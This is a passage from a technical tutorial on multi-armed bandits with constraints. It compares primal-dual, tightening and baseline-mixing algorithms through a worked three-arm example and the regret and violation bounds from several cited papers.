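| 33 | 0.81 | 0.319 | 0.314 | A |

The learner pulls B for 27 rounds, until the multiplier passes 0.8. From round 28 it repeats the block A, B, A, A, B forever, which gives the optimal 60/40 split, while the multiplier moves between 0.78 and 0.82. It never pulls C, because C scores less than B or A at every value the multiplier takes.

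After 1,000 rounds the weak violation is 8.0 and the weak regret is −6.4, and nearly all of both comes from the first 27 rounds. The multiplier never hits an end of its interval in this run, so it always equals 0.1 times the excess cost accumulated so far. Since it never rises above 0.82, the accumulated excess never rises above 8.2, however long the run. Everything proved in this section concerns weak sums. The strong violation is about 125 after 1,000 rounds and keeps growing by 0.6 every five rounds.

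The choice of step size trades off excess cost against reward. With a step size of 0.01, the learner pulls B for 267 rounds before the multiplier reaches the right value, and accumulates an excess cost of about 80. With a step size of 10, the first pull of B raises the multiplier to 3, two pulls of A lower it to 1 and then to 0, and the block B, A, A repeats. The second pull of A would have lowered the multiplier to −1, but step 5 stops it at zero, so the multiplier doesn't reflect all the cost the learner saved. The learner's average cost is 0.267 and its average reward is 0.533, which is 0.027 per round below the optimum.

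### Why regret and violation grow like √T

The proof treats the run as a game between two learners. In each round, a primal learner picks an arm to make the Lagrangian L(a_t, λ_t) large, and a dual learner picks a price to make it small. Write g_t = c(a_t) − τ for the excess cost in round t. The primal learner's regret is measured against the best fixed policy facing the same prices, and the dual learner's against a fixed price λ facing the same arms:

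P = max_π Σ_t L(π, λ_t) − Σ_t L(a_t, λ_t)

Q(λ) = Σ_t L(a_t, λ_t) − Σ_t L(a_t, λ)

When we add these, the payoffs actually played cancel. The best permitted policy π* does no better than the maximum in P, so

Σ_t L(π*, λ_t) − Σ_t L(a_t, λ) ≤ P + Q(λ).

Since π* stays within the threshold, L(π*, λ_t) is at least r* whatever the price. And L(a_t, λ) is r(a_t) − λg_t. Substituting both gives

regret + λ · violation ≤ P + Q(λ), for every λ between 0 and Λ.

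It remains to bound P and Q. For Q, note that cutting a number off at the ends of an interval cannot move it away from a point λ inside the interval. Hence

(λ_{t+1} − λ)² ≤ (λ_t − λ)² + 2η(λ_t − λ)g_t + η²g_t².

Q(λ) equals the sum of (λ − λ_t)g_t. If we rearrange the inequality and sum over rounds, the squared distances cancel in pairs, and with λ_1 = 0 and |g_t| ≤ 1 we get

Q(λ) ≤ λ²/(2η) + ηT/2.

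The first term is large when the step is too small, and the second when the step is too large, which explains the tradeoff in the trace. Noise in the observed costs adds a term of order Λ√T, which has the same order as the rest and which we omit below.

To bound P, suppose every true mean lies inside its confidence interval. Then the optimistic score of a_t is at least the true priced reward of any policy, so the primal learner loses at most (1 + λ_t) times the interval width of a_t in round t. As in an ordinary bandit, the widths of the pulled arms add up to a total W of order √(KT ln T). Since λ_t ≤ Λ, P is at most (1 + Λ)W.

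Setting λ = 0 gives the regret bound directly:

regret ≤ (1 + Λ)W + ηT/2.

For the violation, take λ = Λ and recall that no policy beats r* by more than λ* times its excess cost. Regret is then at least −λ* times violation, which gives

(Λ − λ*) · violation ≤ (1 + Λ)W + Λ²/(2η) + ηT/2.

The inequality is useful only if the largest multiplier is strictly above λ*. In the example, where λ* = 0.8, a learner that pulls B in every round has a regret of −0.24 and a violation of 0.3 per round. Its regret plus λ* times its violation is zero, the same as for an optimal learner, so the inequality at λ* cannot be used to distinguish the two.

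### Choosing the interval and the step

The Slater margin ρ enters the proof only through Λ. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ* is at most 1/ρ, so the choice Λ = 2/ρ keeps Λ − λ* at Λ/2 or more. The step η = Λ/√T then balances the two terms in Q, and the bounds become

regret ≤ (1 + 2/ρ)W + √T/ρ

violation ≤ (2 + ρ)W + 2√T.

The regret and violation bounds both grow like √T, up to a logarithmic factor. A small margin raises the regret bound but leaves the violation bound almost unchanged. In the running example, ρ = 0.2 gives Λ = 10, and the step for 10,000 rounds is 10/100 = 0.1, as used in the trace.

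Zhou and Ji (2022), in *On Kernelized Multi-Armed Bandits with Constraints*, prove bounds of this kind for a wide class of nonlinear reward and cost functions, with equivalent choices of interval and step. Their algorithm differs in step 4, where it uses the pulled arm's optimistic cost estimate instead of its observed cost. The same estimate appears in the arm's score and in the multiplier update, so at λ = 0 its errors cancel, and the regret bound improves from (1 + 2/ρ)W + √T/ρ to W + √T/ρ. The drawback is a slow start. With T = 10,000, the optimistic cost of B stays below 0.3, and the multiplier stays at zero, until the learner has pulled B about 200 times.

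These worst-case bounds are weak for short runs. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, W can be as large as 3,000. The violation bound is then above 6,000, while even a learner that always pulls B accumulates only 3,000 in violation. A designer can therefore infer little from the √T rate about how much violation to expect in a run of this length.

Zhou and Ji also show that the primal learner need not use confidence bounds. Its estimates need only stay close to the truth and, with some fixed probability in each round, be optimistic about the optimal policy. Thompson sampling, which draws a reward function and a cost function from the learner's current beliefs and acts as if they were correct, is a popular alternative. However, Zhou and Ji verify the optimism condition for it only when the optimal policy is a single action, which leaves out mixtures like the 60/40 split. They cover mixtures with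 a variant in which all actions share one random multiple of the confidence radius. If T is unknown, restarting the algorithm with a doubled horizon each time keeps the same rates. They also note that adding a small constant to the cost in the dual update, a form of tightening, can eliminate the total violation.

### Plugging in other learners

The inequality regret + λ · violation ≤ P + Q(λ) holds however the two learners choose. We can therefore use any two algorithms with small regret, as long as their guarantees hold when the payoffs change from round to round, because each learner's payoffs depend on the other's choices.

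Immorlica, Sankararaman and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Bandits with Knapsacks*, built an algorithm on this idea for the knapsack problem, where the run stops when a budget is gone. In their LagrangeBwK, the primal algorithm picks an arm and the dual algorithm picks a resource. With all budgets scaled to the same value B, the payoff for arm a and resource i is

r_t(a) + 1 − (T/B) · c_{t,i}(a).

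The primal algorithm receives the Lagrangian payoff as a reward, and the dual algorithm receives it as a cost. As in any bandit problem, the primal algorithm observes the payoff only for the arm it pulled, but the dual algorithm observes the payoff for every resource, because one pull reveals how much of each resource the arm used.

The learner has the three arms and a cost budget of 300 for 1,000 rounds. Time is also a resource, and each round uses 0.3 of it. The learner may skip a round, with no reward and no cost. This setup gives the following expected payoffs.

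| | Resource: time | Resource: cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| B | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| skip | 0 | 1.00 |

The 60/40 mixture of A and B earns 0.56 in both columns, so the dual algorithm cannot lower its payoff. If the dual algorithm puts a weight of 0.24 on cost and 0.76 on time, A and B both earn 0.56 and the other two rows earn less, so the primal algorithm cannot earn more than 0.56. The game's value is therefore 0.56, the same as the linear program's. The weight of 0.24 on cost corresponds to a multiplier of 0.24 × T/B = 0.8 per unit, which equals λ*.

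When two algorithms with low regret play this game repeatedly, the primal algorithm's average play comes close to an optimal mixture. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total reward falls short of the best achievable by at most order

(T/B) · (R₁ + R₂ + √(T log(dT/δ))),

where R₁ and R₂ are the regret bounds of the two algorithms for payoffs of unit range, d is the number of resources and δ sets the failure probability. Their standard choices are EXP3.P for the arms, a bandit algorithm whose guarantee holds for arbitrary payoff sequences, and Hedge for the resources, which gives each option a weight that shrinks exponentially with its past cost. The shortfall is then of order (T/B)√(KT log(dT/δ)). This is close to optimal when the budget and the best total reward both grow in proportion to T, and it becomes trivial when the budget is only about √T.

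Stopping early does not weaken the reward guarantee. Suppose the cost budget B runs out in round s. Compare the dual algorithm with one that picked cost in every round. Total consumption has just passed B, so the payoffs under that choice add up to less than the reward earned plus s − T. By the regret guarantees, they also add up to at least s times the value of the game, minus the error terms. So the reward earned is at least s times the value plus T − s, minus the errors. Each of the T − s missing rounds was worth at most 1, so the added T − s makes up for them.

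### Contexts and general constraints

*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2023) extends the method by letting the learner see a context before each pull, such as a description of the customer, and by allowing more general constraints. These may be upper limits (packing) or lower limits (covering) on total consumption, and a pull may replenish a resource or use it up. The run always lasts T rounds, so the learner can violate constraints and the analysis has to bound the violation.

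This requires a higher maximum price. In LagrangeBwK the dual weights add up to 1, so the price of any resource is at most T/B. That is just the worst-case bound on λ* when the safe policy is to skip, since skipping leaves a margin of B/T, and the violation argument needs prices strictly above λ*. Slivkins and colleagues therefore multiply the constraint terms in the payoff by a factor η ≥ 1, which is not the step size used earlier. If some policy satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least a fraction ζ of its limit, they set η = 2/ζ. They prove that regret and the largest violation are then both at most of order

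(T/B) · (1/ζ) · R,

where R combines the regret of the two plugged-in algorithms with the noise and grows like √T in most applications. In the running example arm A costs 0.1 against a limit of 0.3, so ζ is 2/3 and η is 3. The highest price is 3/0.3 = 10, the same as 2/ρ. The learner has to know ζ, but it does not need to know which policy achieves it.

An earlier version of the theorem gave the √T rate only if an optimal policy satisfied every constraint with slack, which excluded problems in which a constraint binds. The 2024 revision removed this requirement.

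To handle contexts, the primal algorithm relies on regression. It keeps one regression model for the reward and one for each resource, combines their predictions into an estimated payoff for each arm at the current prices, and turns the estimates into probabilities. In its simplest form, every arm except the best-looking one gets probability

1/(K + γ · gap),

where the gap is the difference between its estimated payoff and the best one, and γ controls how much the learner explores. The best-looking arm gets the rest. With γ = 100, a price of zero and accurate estimates for the three arms, B gets about 95%, C 3% and A 2%. This technique comes from an existing algorithm called SquareCB. For a fixed number of arms, R is then of order √(dTU) up to logarithmic factors, where U bounds the total squared error of each regression model. If the model class is finite and contains the truth, U grows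 only with the logarithm of its size.

So any regression method with a bound on its squared error gives a constrained learner with a known rate. This generality makes the bound weaker when the budget is small. Slivkins and colleagues point out that their bound has an extra factor of T/B, whereas a method by Agrawal and Devanur already achieves order √(KT) for both regret and violation when there are no contexts.

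### When the margin is zero or unknown

So far the learner has had to know ρ or ζ to set Λ, the largest value its multiplier λ can take. The proof still bounds regret and violation when no positive margin is available. Total reward is at most T, so regret is at least −T, and setting λ = Λ gives a violation of at most T/Λ plus terms of order √T. The regret bound is still proportional to Λ√T. With Λ = T^(1/4), both bounds are of order T^(3/4), which is how Slivkins and colleagues obtain a T^(3/4) guarantee for any problem that has a solution. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, T^(3/4) is about 32 times as large as √T.

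This is a worst case over all problems, because the proof needs a bound on λ*, and a margin is only one way to get it. With a threshold of 0.1 in the running example, ρ is zero but 0.8 is still an optimal multiplier. A learner given this value could set Λ = 2 and keep the √T rate.

If a margin exists but the learner does not know it, the learner can drop the upper limit on the price altogether. Suppose again that it knows the averages. The arm it pulls scores at least as well as a policy with margin ρ, so

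r(a_t) − λ_t g_t ≥ r(π̄) + λ_t ρ,

and hence g_t ≤ −ρ + 1/λ_t. Once the price is above 2/ρ, every pull costs at least ρ/2 less than the threshold, and the price falls. It can therefore never exceed 2/ρ by more than one step, even though the learner never used ρ. The violation is at most the final price divided by the step size. With a step of 1/√T, that is about 2√T/ρ, and regret is at most √T/2. Liu and colleagues rely on an argument of this type in their 2021 analysis.

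With estimated costs, the dual variable need not fall in every round, which makes it harder to bound. Guo and Liu (2024) bound it by tracking it over many rounds at a time in *Stochastic Constrained Contextual Bandits via Lyapunov Optimization Based Estimation to Decision Framework*. Their algorithm, LOE2D, is a regression-based learner like that of Slivkins and colleagues, but it puts no upper limit on the dual variable. It also divides the gaps between arms by one plus the current dual variable before turning them into probabilities, so that exploration adapts to the accumulated violation. LOE2D does not need the margin as an input, and it achieves order T^(3/4) in general and √T/ρ² when the margin is large enough, leaving out the regression error.

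The factor 1/ρ² is worse than the 1/ρ available to a learner that knows the margin. For ρ = 0.2, the factors are 25 and 5. Ignoring constants, √T/ρ² is smaller than T^(3/4) only when T exceeds 1/ρ⁸, which is about 390,000 rounds for ρ = 0.2. Still, in experiments on classification and ranking data, Guo and Liu found that LOE2D earned more reward with less violation than the algorithm of Slivkins and colleagues.

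*Triple-Optimistic Learning for Stochastic Contextual Bandits with General Constraints* (Guo, Zu and Liu, 2025) improved these rates again by using optimism in the dual update as well as in the estimates and the choice of arm. Its regret and violation are both of order √T, without the factor 1/ρ, whether or not a margin exists. So for fixed distributions, the earlier dependence on the margin came from the algorithms and their analyses, not from the problem itself. The lower bound of order 1/d² from the first section still holds for learners that must respect the threshold in every round.

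Methods without a multiplier do not have this difficulty. Suppose the learner solves the linear program with optimistic rewards and optimistic costs each round. If the confidence intervals hold, the best permitted policy satisfies the optimistic constraint, so the solution's optimistic reward is at least r*. Its true reward is therefore at most one expected interval width below r*, and its true cost is at most one such width above the threshold. Summed over the run, strong regret and strong violation are both of order √(KT ln T), and neither depends on ρ. Efroni and colleagues used this argument in the episodic setting in 2020, assuming only that some policy satisfies the constraints. Similarly, *Beyond Primal-Dual Methods in Bandits with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2024) replaces the multiplier with an optimistic estimate of the set of permitted policies and gets order √T regret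 without a margin.

| Method | Known in advance | Rate with margin ρ | Rate with zero margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slivkins and colleagues, high price set from the margin | the margin | √T/ρ | none |
| Slivkins and colleagues, high price set from T | no margin | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Guo and Liu | no margin | smaller of √T/ρ² and T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| Guo and colleagues | no margin | √T | √T |
| Optimistic linear program | no margin | √T, strong sums | √T, strong sums |

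Linear programs can also exploit more of a problem's structure. Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints*, study a learner that must secure a minimum average revenue for each arm across contexts. One of their algorithms estimates the constraints optimistically. Its strong regret grows only as a power of log T, and its strong violation is of order √T. The other algorithm estimates the constraints pessimistically, which swaps the two rates. They argue that primal-dual methods are suboptimal for this problem because their regret and violation are both of order √T. Their analysis assumes that the learner knows how often each context occurs.

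### The computing cost

The main reason to accept weaker guarantees from a primal-dual learner is that each round takes little computation. With K arms and m constraints, it computes K scores and updates m multipliers. Liu and colleagues note that the computation needed to update the multipliers depends only on the number of constraints, so the algorithm takes about as long as its unconstrained counterpart. In the regression-based version, the learner updates m + 1 models and evaluates each once per arm.

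For a small bandit with one constraint, this advantage hardly matters, because checking single arms and pairs is enough to solve the linear program. It matters more with contexts. A limit on total cost ties all contexts together, because money saved on one kind of customer can be spent on another. The linear program therefore needs a variable for every combination of context and arm, which means 30,000 variables for 10,000 kinds of customer and three arms. A primal-dual learner only scores the three arms for the current customer, because the price already reflects what all the other customers cost.

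The linear programs that Efroni and colleagues compare grow with episode length. Their sizes are proportional to S·A·H and S²·A·H, for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, the programs have about 20,000 and 2 million variables, and a learner that uses either one has to solve a new program before every episode. Once a primal-dual learner fixes the Lagrange multiplier, it has no constraint to handle and can find its policy by working backwards from the last step, as in an ordinary decision process.

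## Tightening the threshold to bound total violation

The basic primal-dual learner violates the constraint because its multiplier rises only when cost exceeds the threshold. In the running example with 10,000 rounds, the learner must accumulate an excess of 8 before the multiplier reaches its correct value of 0.8. This excess grows like √T in longer runs.

Tightening can raise the multiplier even when the learner does not exceed the threshold. Suppose the learner adds a small amount to each observed cost before updating the multiplier. The multiplier then reaches 0.8 when the true excess plus the added amounts total 8. If the added amounts alone total 8 over the run, the learner finishes exactly on the threshold. It earns 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 less reward than the untightened learner, which gained that much by exceeding the threshold.

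When the averages are unknown, a learner can't compute the right total in advance. It needs a schedule that is large enough in the worst case without giving up too much reward.

### The price of a stricter threshold

In the example, the best achievable reward has slope 0.8 in the threshold, so a fixed tightening of 0.1 lowers reward by 0.08 per round. That adds up to 800 over 10,000 rounds and 80,000 over a million. If the tightening in round t is 1/√t instead, the total tightening over T rounds is about 2√T. Over 10,000 rounds the total is 199, which lowers reward by about 160. Over a million rounds the loss is about 1,600, or 0.0016 per round. The total loss grows like √T, as regret from learning already does, so the decaying schedule doesn't change the rate of the regret bound.

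Liu and colleagues bound this loss in reward without knowing the slope. They mix the best permitted policy with a policy that has Slater margin ρ, playing the second with probability ε/ρ. The mixture's expected cost is at least ε below the threshold, and because rewards are at most 1, it loses at most ε/ρ in reward. With ρ = 0.2, the bound is 5ε. In the example, mixing in arm A this way gives the best policy under the stricter threshold, but it loses only 0.8ε because A earns 0.16 less than the optimum.

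A fixed tightening is still reasonable when the goal is to eliminate violation quickly. For fairness constraints, *On the Regularity and Fairness of Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) proves that a fixed tightening ε of at most half the margin brings the cumulative violation to zero after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε. But the tightening keeps adding to the learner's regret long after that point.

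### The pessimistic-optimistic algorithm

In 2021, Liu and colleagues combined the decaying schedule with a primal-dual learner. Their algorithm extends *POND* (2020), which achieves regret of order √T and constant violation for ordinary multi-armed bandits. The newer version also handles contexts and rewards that are linear in known features. It keeps a virtual queue Q_t, a number that starts at zero. With one constraint, round t goes as follows.

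1. Set the scale V_t = ρ√(2t/3) and the tightening ε_t = √(6/t).
2. Observe the context and the cost that each action would have in this round.
3. For each action, compute the highest mean reward consistent with the data so far, and cap it at 1.
4. Take the action with the highest optimistic reward minus Q_t/V_t times its cost.
5. Add the cost of that action minus the threshold, plus ε_t, to the queue. If the result is below 0, set it to 0.
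6. Observe the reward and update the reward estimates.

The queue records past violation. It grows when cost exceeds the tightened threshold and shrinks when cost falls below it. Dividing the queue by V_t gives a multiplier. With a constant V_t and no tightening, this would be the basic learner with step size 1/V_t and no upper limit on the multiplier. Because V_t grows like √t, a given excess raises the multiplier less later in the run. The schedules for V_t and ε_t do not depend on T. The algorithm is optimistic about reward in step 3 and pessimistic about cost in step 5, where it counts more cost than the action had.

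Suppose the learner knows the three arms' mean rewards and each arm always costs exactly its average. The queue is empty in round 1, so the learner pulls B. That raises the queue to 0.3 + 2.45 = 2.75 and the multiplier to about 12. The learner then pulls A until about round 540, when the tightening has become small, and alternates between A and B for the rest of the run. Its total cost is within the limit from the third round onwards. After 10,000 rounds, its total cost is about 2,530, against a limit of 3,000, and its regret is about 380. This is far more cautious than the example requires, since a total tightening of 8 would have been enough for the basic learner.

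Step 2 gives the learner much more information than a bandit learner has, because it reveals the current round's costs before the learner chooses an arm. Suppose costs are 0 or 1 and independent across arms, so that B costs 0 in 40% of rounds. A learner that pulls B in those rounds and A in the others earns 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56, the same as the benchmark, at an expected cost of 0.06. The benchmark covers only policies that choose without seeing the current round's costs. Assuming that costs are visible in advance makes sense when a dispatcher knows how much capacity each assignment would use, but not when the cost is a side effect that appears after treatment.

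### Why the queue stays short

Write g_t for the cost in round t minus the true threshold. Cutting the queue off at zero can only make it longer, so after T rounds it is at least the sum of all g_t and all ε_t. Rearranged,

violation ≤ E[Q_{T+1}] − Σ_t ε_t.

The tightening totals about 2√(6T), or 4.9√T, so the violation stops growing if the expected queue is at most a constant plus a smaller multiple of √T.

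To show this, Liu and colleagues use a Lyapunov drift argument, a standard tool for proving that queues remain stable. It tracks the square of the queue. From step 5,

(Q_{t+1}² − Q_t²)/2 ≤ Q_t(g_t + ε_t) + 1 + ε_t².

The action in step 4 scores at least as well on average as a policy with margin ρ. Switching to that policy would lower the optimistic reward by at most 1, so the average of Q_t g_t is at most V_t − ρQ_t. Substituting this gives

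expected change in Q²/2 ≤ V_t + 1 + ε_t² − (ρ − ε_t)Q_t.

Once ε_t is at most ρ/2, the last term is at most −ρQ_t/2. If the queue is also longer than 4(V_t + 1 + ε_t²)/ρ, the first three terms offset at most half of this, and the queue shrinks by at least ρ/4 per round on average. So it keeps returning to about 4V_t/ρ, which is 3.3√t for the chosen V_t. One can also show that the probability of a longer queue falls exponentially with its distance above this level, so random fluctuations add only a constant to the expected length. The accumulated tightening of 4.9√t eventually exceeds 3.3√t plus this constant.

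The proof needs a positive margin in two places. Without one, no policy can reliably shorten a long queue, and there may be no policy that satisfies the tightened threshold, however small the tightening. Methods that don't require a margin, such as those of Guo et al. and Yu et al., therefore have violation bounds that grow like √T or slightly faster.

The learner also has to know the margin to set V_t. An overestimate makes the queue settle at a higher level, and the proof fails once the estimate is 1.5 times the true margin. An underestimate is safe but raises the regret bound. Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, use a queue without tightening and don't need to know the margin. For a fixed number of arms, their expected violation, averaged over all points in the run, is of order √T/ρ apart from regression error. This improves on Guo and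 Liu's bound by a factor of ρ but still grows with T.

### How large the constant is

For one constraint, Liu and colleagues prove that the violation after t rounds is at most

(48/ρ) ln(16/ρ) + 24/ρ² + 30/ρ + 8 − √t,

or zero if this is negative. The regret is at most

60/ρ³ + 4√6 · √t/ρ

plus the cost of learning the rewards, which is of order d√t for d features, up to logarithmic factors.

With a margin of ρ = 0.2, the four constants in the violation bound are about 1,052, 600, 150 and 8, which add up to 1,810. The bound therefore reaches zero only when √t is 1,810, after about 3.3 million rounds. Halving the margin to 0.1 raises the number of rounds to about 26 million. With two constraints and a margin of 0.2, the general form of the bound reaches zero after about 40 million rounds.

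Over 10,000 rounds, the bound on total violation is 1,710. A learner that always pulls B accumulates 3,000, so the bound rules out little. Below about 5,800 rounds, the bound is larger than the violation from always pulling B. The regret bound is even weaker. Its first two terms add up to 12,400 over 10,000 rounds, while always pulling A has regret of only 1,600.

Much of this comes from the proof. To get the 600, it assumes that each of the first 600 pulls exceeds the threshold by 1, although even B exceeds it by only 0.3 on average. To get the 1,052, it allows for a queue that can jump by up to 2 in a round but drifts down by only 0.05. The proof also rounds the difference between the two multiples of √t down from 1.63 to 1. Without this rounding, the 3.3 million rounds would fall to about 1.2 million.

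The experiments of Liu and colleagues also suggest that violation can disappear much sooner. They simulated the routing of hospital patients to wards under limits on capacity, fairness and nursing resources. In a representative run of 10,000 rounds, the three kinds of violation reached zero after 32, 50 and 54 rounds. However, they used a weaker tightening and a larger V_t than those in the theorem, so the theorem does not cover this run. In their other experiment, which had four arms, the algorithm had lower regret than an earlier one. That experiment does not test violation, because the mean costs of the arms are 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2 and the limit is 0.5, so no choice of arms could exceed the limit in expectation.

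Kim and Lee (2023) need similarly large constants in *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints*. They add C/√t to the queue in each round, which lowers the violation bound by order C√T and raises the regret bound by the same order. If C is large enough, the expected total violation is zero for sufficiently long runs. When the bounds on the gradients, the costs and the size of the decision set are all 1 and the margin is 0.2, their condition requires C to be at least 280. The tightening then exceeds the margin for about the first two million rounds, during which there may be no fixed decision that satisfies the tightened constraint.

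### When costs appear only after the pull

Liu and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner observes only the cost of the action it took, for a single cost that is linear in known features. This version replaces the costs in steps 4 and 5 with optimistic estimates. These tend to be too low, so the queue leaves out some of the true cost, and the missing amount can grow like d√T ln T. The tightening must also make up for this amount, so it increases to 4d ln(1 + T)/√t.

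The violation bound now depends on T because it contains the term 128d² ln²(1 + T)/ρ². It still reaches zero eventually, but if we treat the three arms as three separate features and set ρ = 0.2, that takes more than 12 billion rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the tightening never falls below 1.1, more than five times the margin, so no policy satisfies the tightened threshold in any round. In practice, a designer would have to choose smaller constants and give up the guarantee.

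Cayci, Zheng and Eryilmaz (2021), in *A Lyapunov-Based Methodology for Constrained Optimization with Bandit Feedback*, obtain zero violation for unrelated arms under true bandit feedback. In their problem, each pull uses a random amount of a budget B and incurs a penalty, and the run ends when the budget is gone. The expected total penalty may not exceed c per unit of budget. Their learner uses the same kind of queue and tightens the threshold by a fixed amount of order √(ln B/B). They prove regret of order √(KB ln B) for K arms and zero violation once the budget is large enough. Tightening therefore works without seeing every cost in advance, but the learner must know the budget and a lower bound on the margin.

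### Only the running total is safe

All of these guarantees apply to the running total, in which rounds below the threshold offset rounds above it. In the run with known averages, the total cost stays within its limit from the third round on, yet the learner pulls B about 3,050 times in 10,000 rounds. Step 4 picks a single action, so the policy's expected cost in each of those rounds is 0.6, twice the threshold. The strong violation is about 920, compared with about 1,200 for the basic learner without tightening. The strong violation still grows in proportion to T, because the tightening fades and the learner approaches the usual pattern of two pulls of B in every five.

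The queue does prevent the learner from building up a large surplus and using it all at once. As Sarkar and Sinha note, a queue with a floor at zero equals the largest total excess over any stretch of consecutive rounds ending at the current round. Near round 10,000 of the example, the queue is about 13, so no stretch ending there can have exceeded the threshold by more than about 13 in total. That still allows about 40 pulls of B in a row. Sarkar and Sinha say that applications with a limit on every round need stronger enforcement. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* shows that a decaying margin can also help limit strong violation in episodic problems, but only with further changes that stop the policy from oscillating.

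## Satisfying the constraint in every round

Even with tightening, the primal-dual learner pulls B outright in about 30% of rounds. A hard constraint rules this out by requiring that, with high probability, every policy the learner plays over the whole run satisfies the threshold.

In round 1, the learner has no data and knows only that mean costs lie between 0 and 1, so any policy it picks might cost more than 0.3. A positive Slater margin guarantees that a safe policy exists but doesn't identify one. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore assume that the learner knows a baseline, such as the strategy a company already uses. In the running example, the baseline is arm A, with known cost 0.1 and margin d = 0.2.

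### Mixing with the baseline

The baseline's margin lets the learner try arms that may be unsafe. Let b be the baseline's cost and w the pessimistic cost of a candidate arm, meaning the highest mean cost consistent with the data. If w is at most τ, the learner can play the candidate alone. Otherwise it plays the candidate with probability q and the baseline with probability 1 − q, and the mixture is safe if

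q·w + (1 − q)·b ≤ τ.

The largest such q is (τ − b)/(w − b), so the baseline gets probability

(w − τ)/(w − b).

Before the first pull of B, its pessimistic cost is 1, so the learner can play it with probability 0.2/0.9 = 0.22. Each pull narrows the confidence interval, and the probability rises. The table assumes 10,000 rounds, the usual radius of √(2 ln T / n) after n pulls, and an observed average cost for B of exactly 0.6.

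| Pulls of B so far | Pessimistic cost of B | Probability of B | True expected cost | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 115 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 205 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 460 | 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| 1,840 | 0.7 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| no limit | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The learner needs about 900 rounds to reach the second row. If it already knows the rewards and mixes only A and B, it pulls B about 3,100 times in 10,000 rounds, compared with 4,000 under the optimal policy, and loses about 350 in reward. Once the pessimistic cost is below 1, the expected loss per pull of B equals the multiplier (0.8) times the current radius. Since the radius shrinks like 1/√n, the total loss grows like √T.

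The margin determines how fast the learner can explore. The learner can always give an untried arm a probability of at least d, so exploring takes at most 1/d times as long as it would without the constraint. If C were the baseline, the margin would be zero, so the learner could never try a new arm and would have to play C forever.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

A real learner doesn't know the rewards either, and has to decide which candidates should get the available probability. In 2020, Pacchiano and colleagues proposed an algorithm for this called OPB (optimistic-pessimistic bandit). In each round, it takes these steps.

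1. For each arm except the baseline, compute a pessimistic cost, the observed average plus the radius. For the baseline, use the known cost.
2. For each arm, compute an optimistic reward, the observed average plus α times the radius, where α is at least 1.
3. Solve the linear program over arms with these rewards and costs.
4. Draw an arm from the solution and observe its reward and cost.

If every true cost lies below its pessimistic estimate, any policy that passes the test in step 3 is safe. As before, checking single arms and pairs of arms is enough to solve the program. Learners in episodic problems use the same idea, with a baseline policy in place of a baseline arm.

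The factor α is needed because the best policy may fail the test. When B's pessimistic cost is 0.9, for example, the optimal 60/40 mixture has a pessimistic cost of 0.42 and fails. The usual analysis of optimism requires the chosen policy's optimistic reward to be at least r*, the best permitted reward. This is guaranteed when the best policy is among the candidates, but here the test may have excluded it.

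This can go wrong if we change the example so that B's mean cost is 0.35 and C's mean reward is 0.68. The best policy then plays B with probability 0.8 and A otherwise, for a reward of 0.72. Suppose the learner has played C so often that C's radius is close to 0, while B's is still 0.3. B's pessimistic cost is then 0.65, so the learner can play B with probability at most 0.36. With α = 1, B's optimistic reward is 1.1 (the algorithm does not cap it at 1), which gives the mixture of A and B an estimated reward of 0.655. This is less than C's 0.68, so the learner keeps playing C, collects no more data on B, and loses 0.04 per round relative to the best policy.

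A wider reward interval prevents this. In the changed example the multiplier is 0.4/0.25 = 1.6, so each unit of uncertainty about B's cost can make the learner underestimate the reward by up to 1.6 units. With α = 1.6, the mixture appears to earn exactly 0.72, and the learner tries B again.

This calculation assumed that B's observed averages were exact. In general, an average can be wrong by one radius, so a pessimistic cost can exceed the true cost by two. Let β be the average radius of the arms in the best policy, weighted by their probabilities and leaving out the baseline. The best policy's pessimistic cost is then at most τ + 2β. By the mixing rule, the learner can play it with probability γ = d/(d + 2β) and the baseline otherwise. This lowers the true reward by (1 − γ)(r* − r₀), where r₀ is the baseline's reward. The wider interval raises the optimistic reward by at least γ(α − 1)β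 above the true one. The gain covers the loss if

α ≥ 1 + 2(r* − r₀)/d.

The ratio (r* − r₀)/d also bounds the multiplier. In the running example it is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8, so α = 2.6 would be enough. But the learner does not know r*, so in 2020 Pacchiano and colleagues replaced r* − r₀ with 1, which gives α = 1 + 2/d = 11. Their 2024 version uses 1 − r₀, which gives α = 7.

The regret bound grows in proportion to α. With probability at least 1 − δ, Pacchiano and colleagues bound the regret of OPB by

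(1 + 2(1 − r₀)/d) · (2√(2KT ln(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T ln(2/δ) ln(4KT/δ))).

For the three arms with δ = 0.01, the bound is about 40,000 after 10,000 rounds, whereas always playing A has a regret of 1,600. The bound falls below the regret of always playing A only after about 9 million rounds. Wide intervals are also a problem in practice. With α = 7, the bonus added to an arm's observed reward stays above 1 until the learner has pulled the arm about 900 times, so in a short run the learner can hardly tell good arms from bad ones. A designer who expects a multiplier well below the worst case would do better with a smaller α, although the proof no longer applies if α is too small.

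If the learner knows that A is safe but not its exact reward and cost, it can first play A until it has estimated the margin d to within a factor of two. This adds regret of order (1 − r₀)/d² or 1/(1 − r₀), whichever is larger, times a logarithm. With several constraints, d is A's smallest margin.

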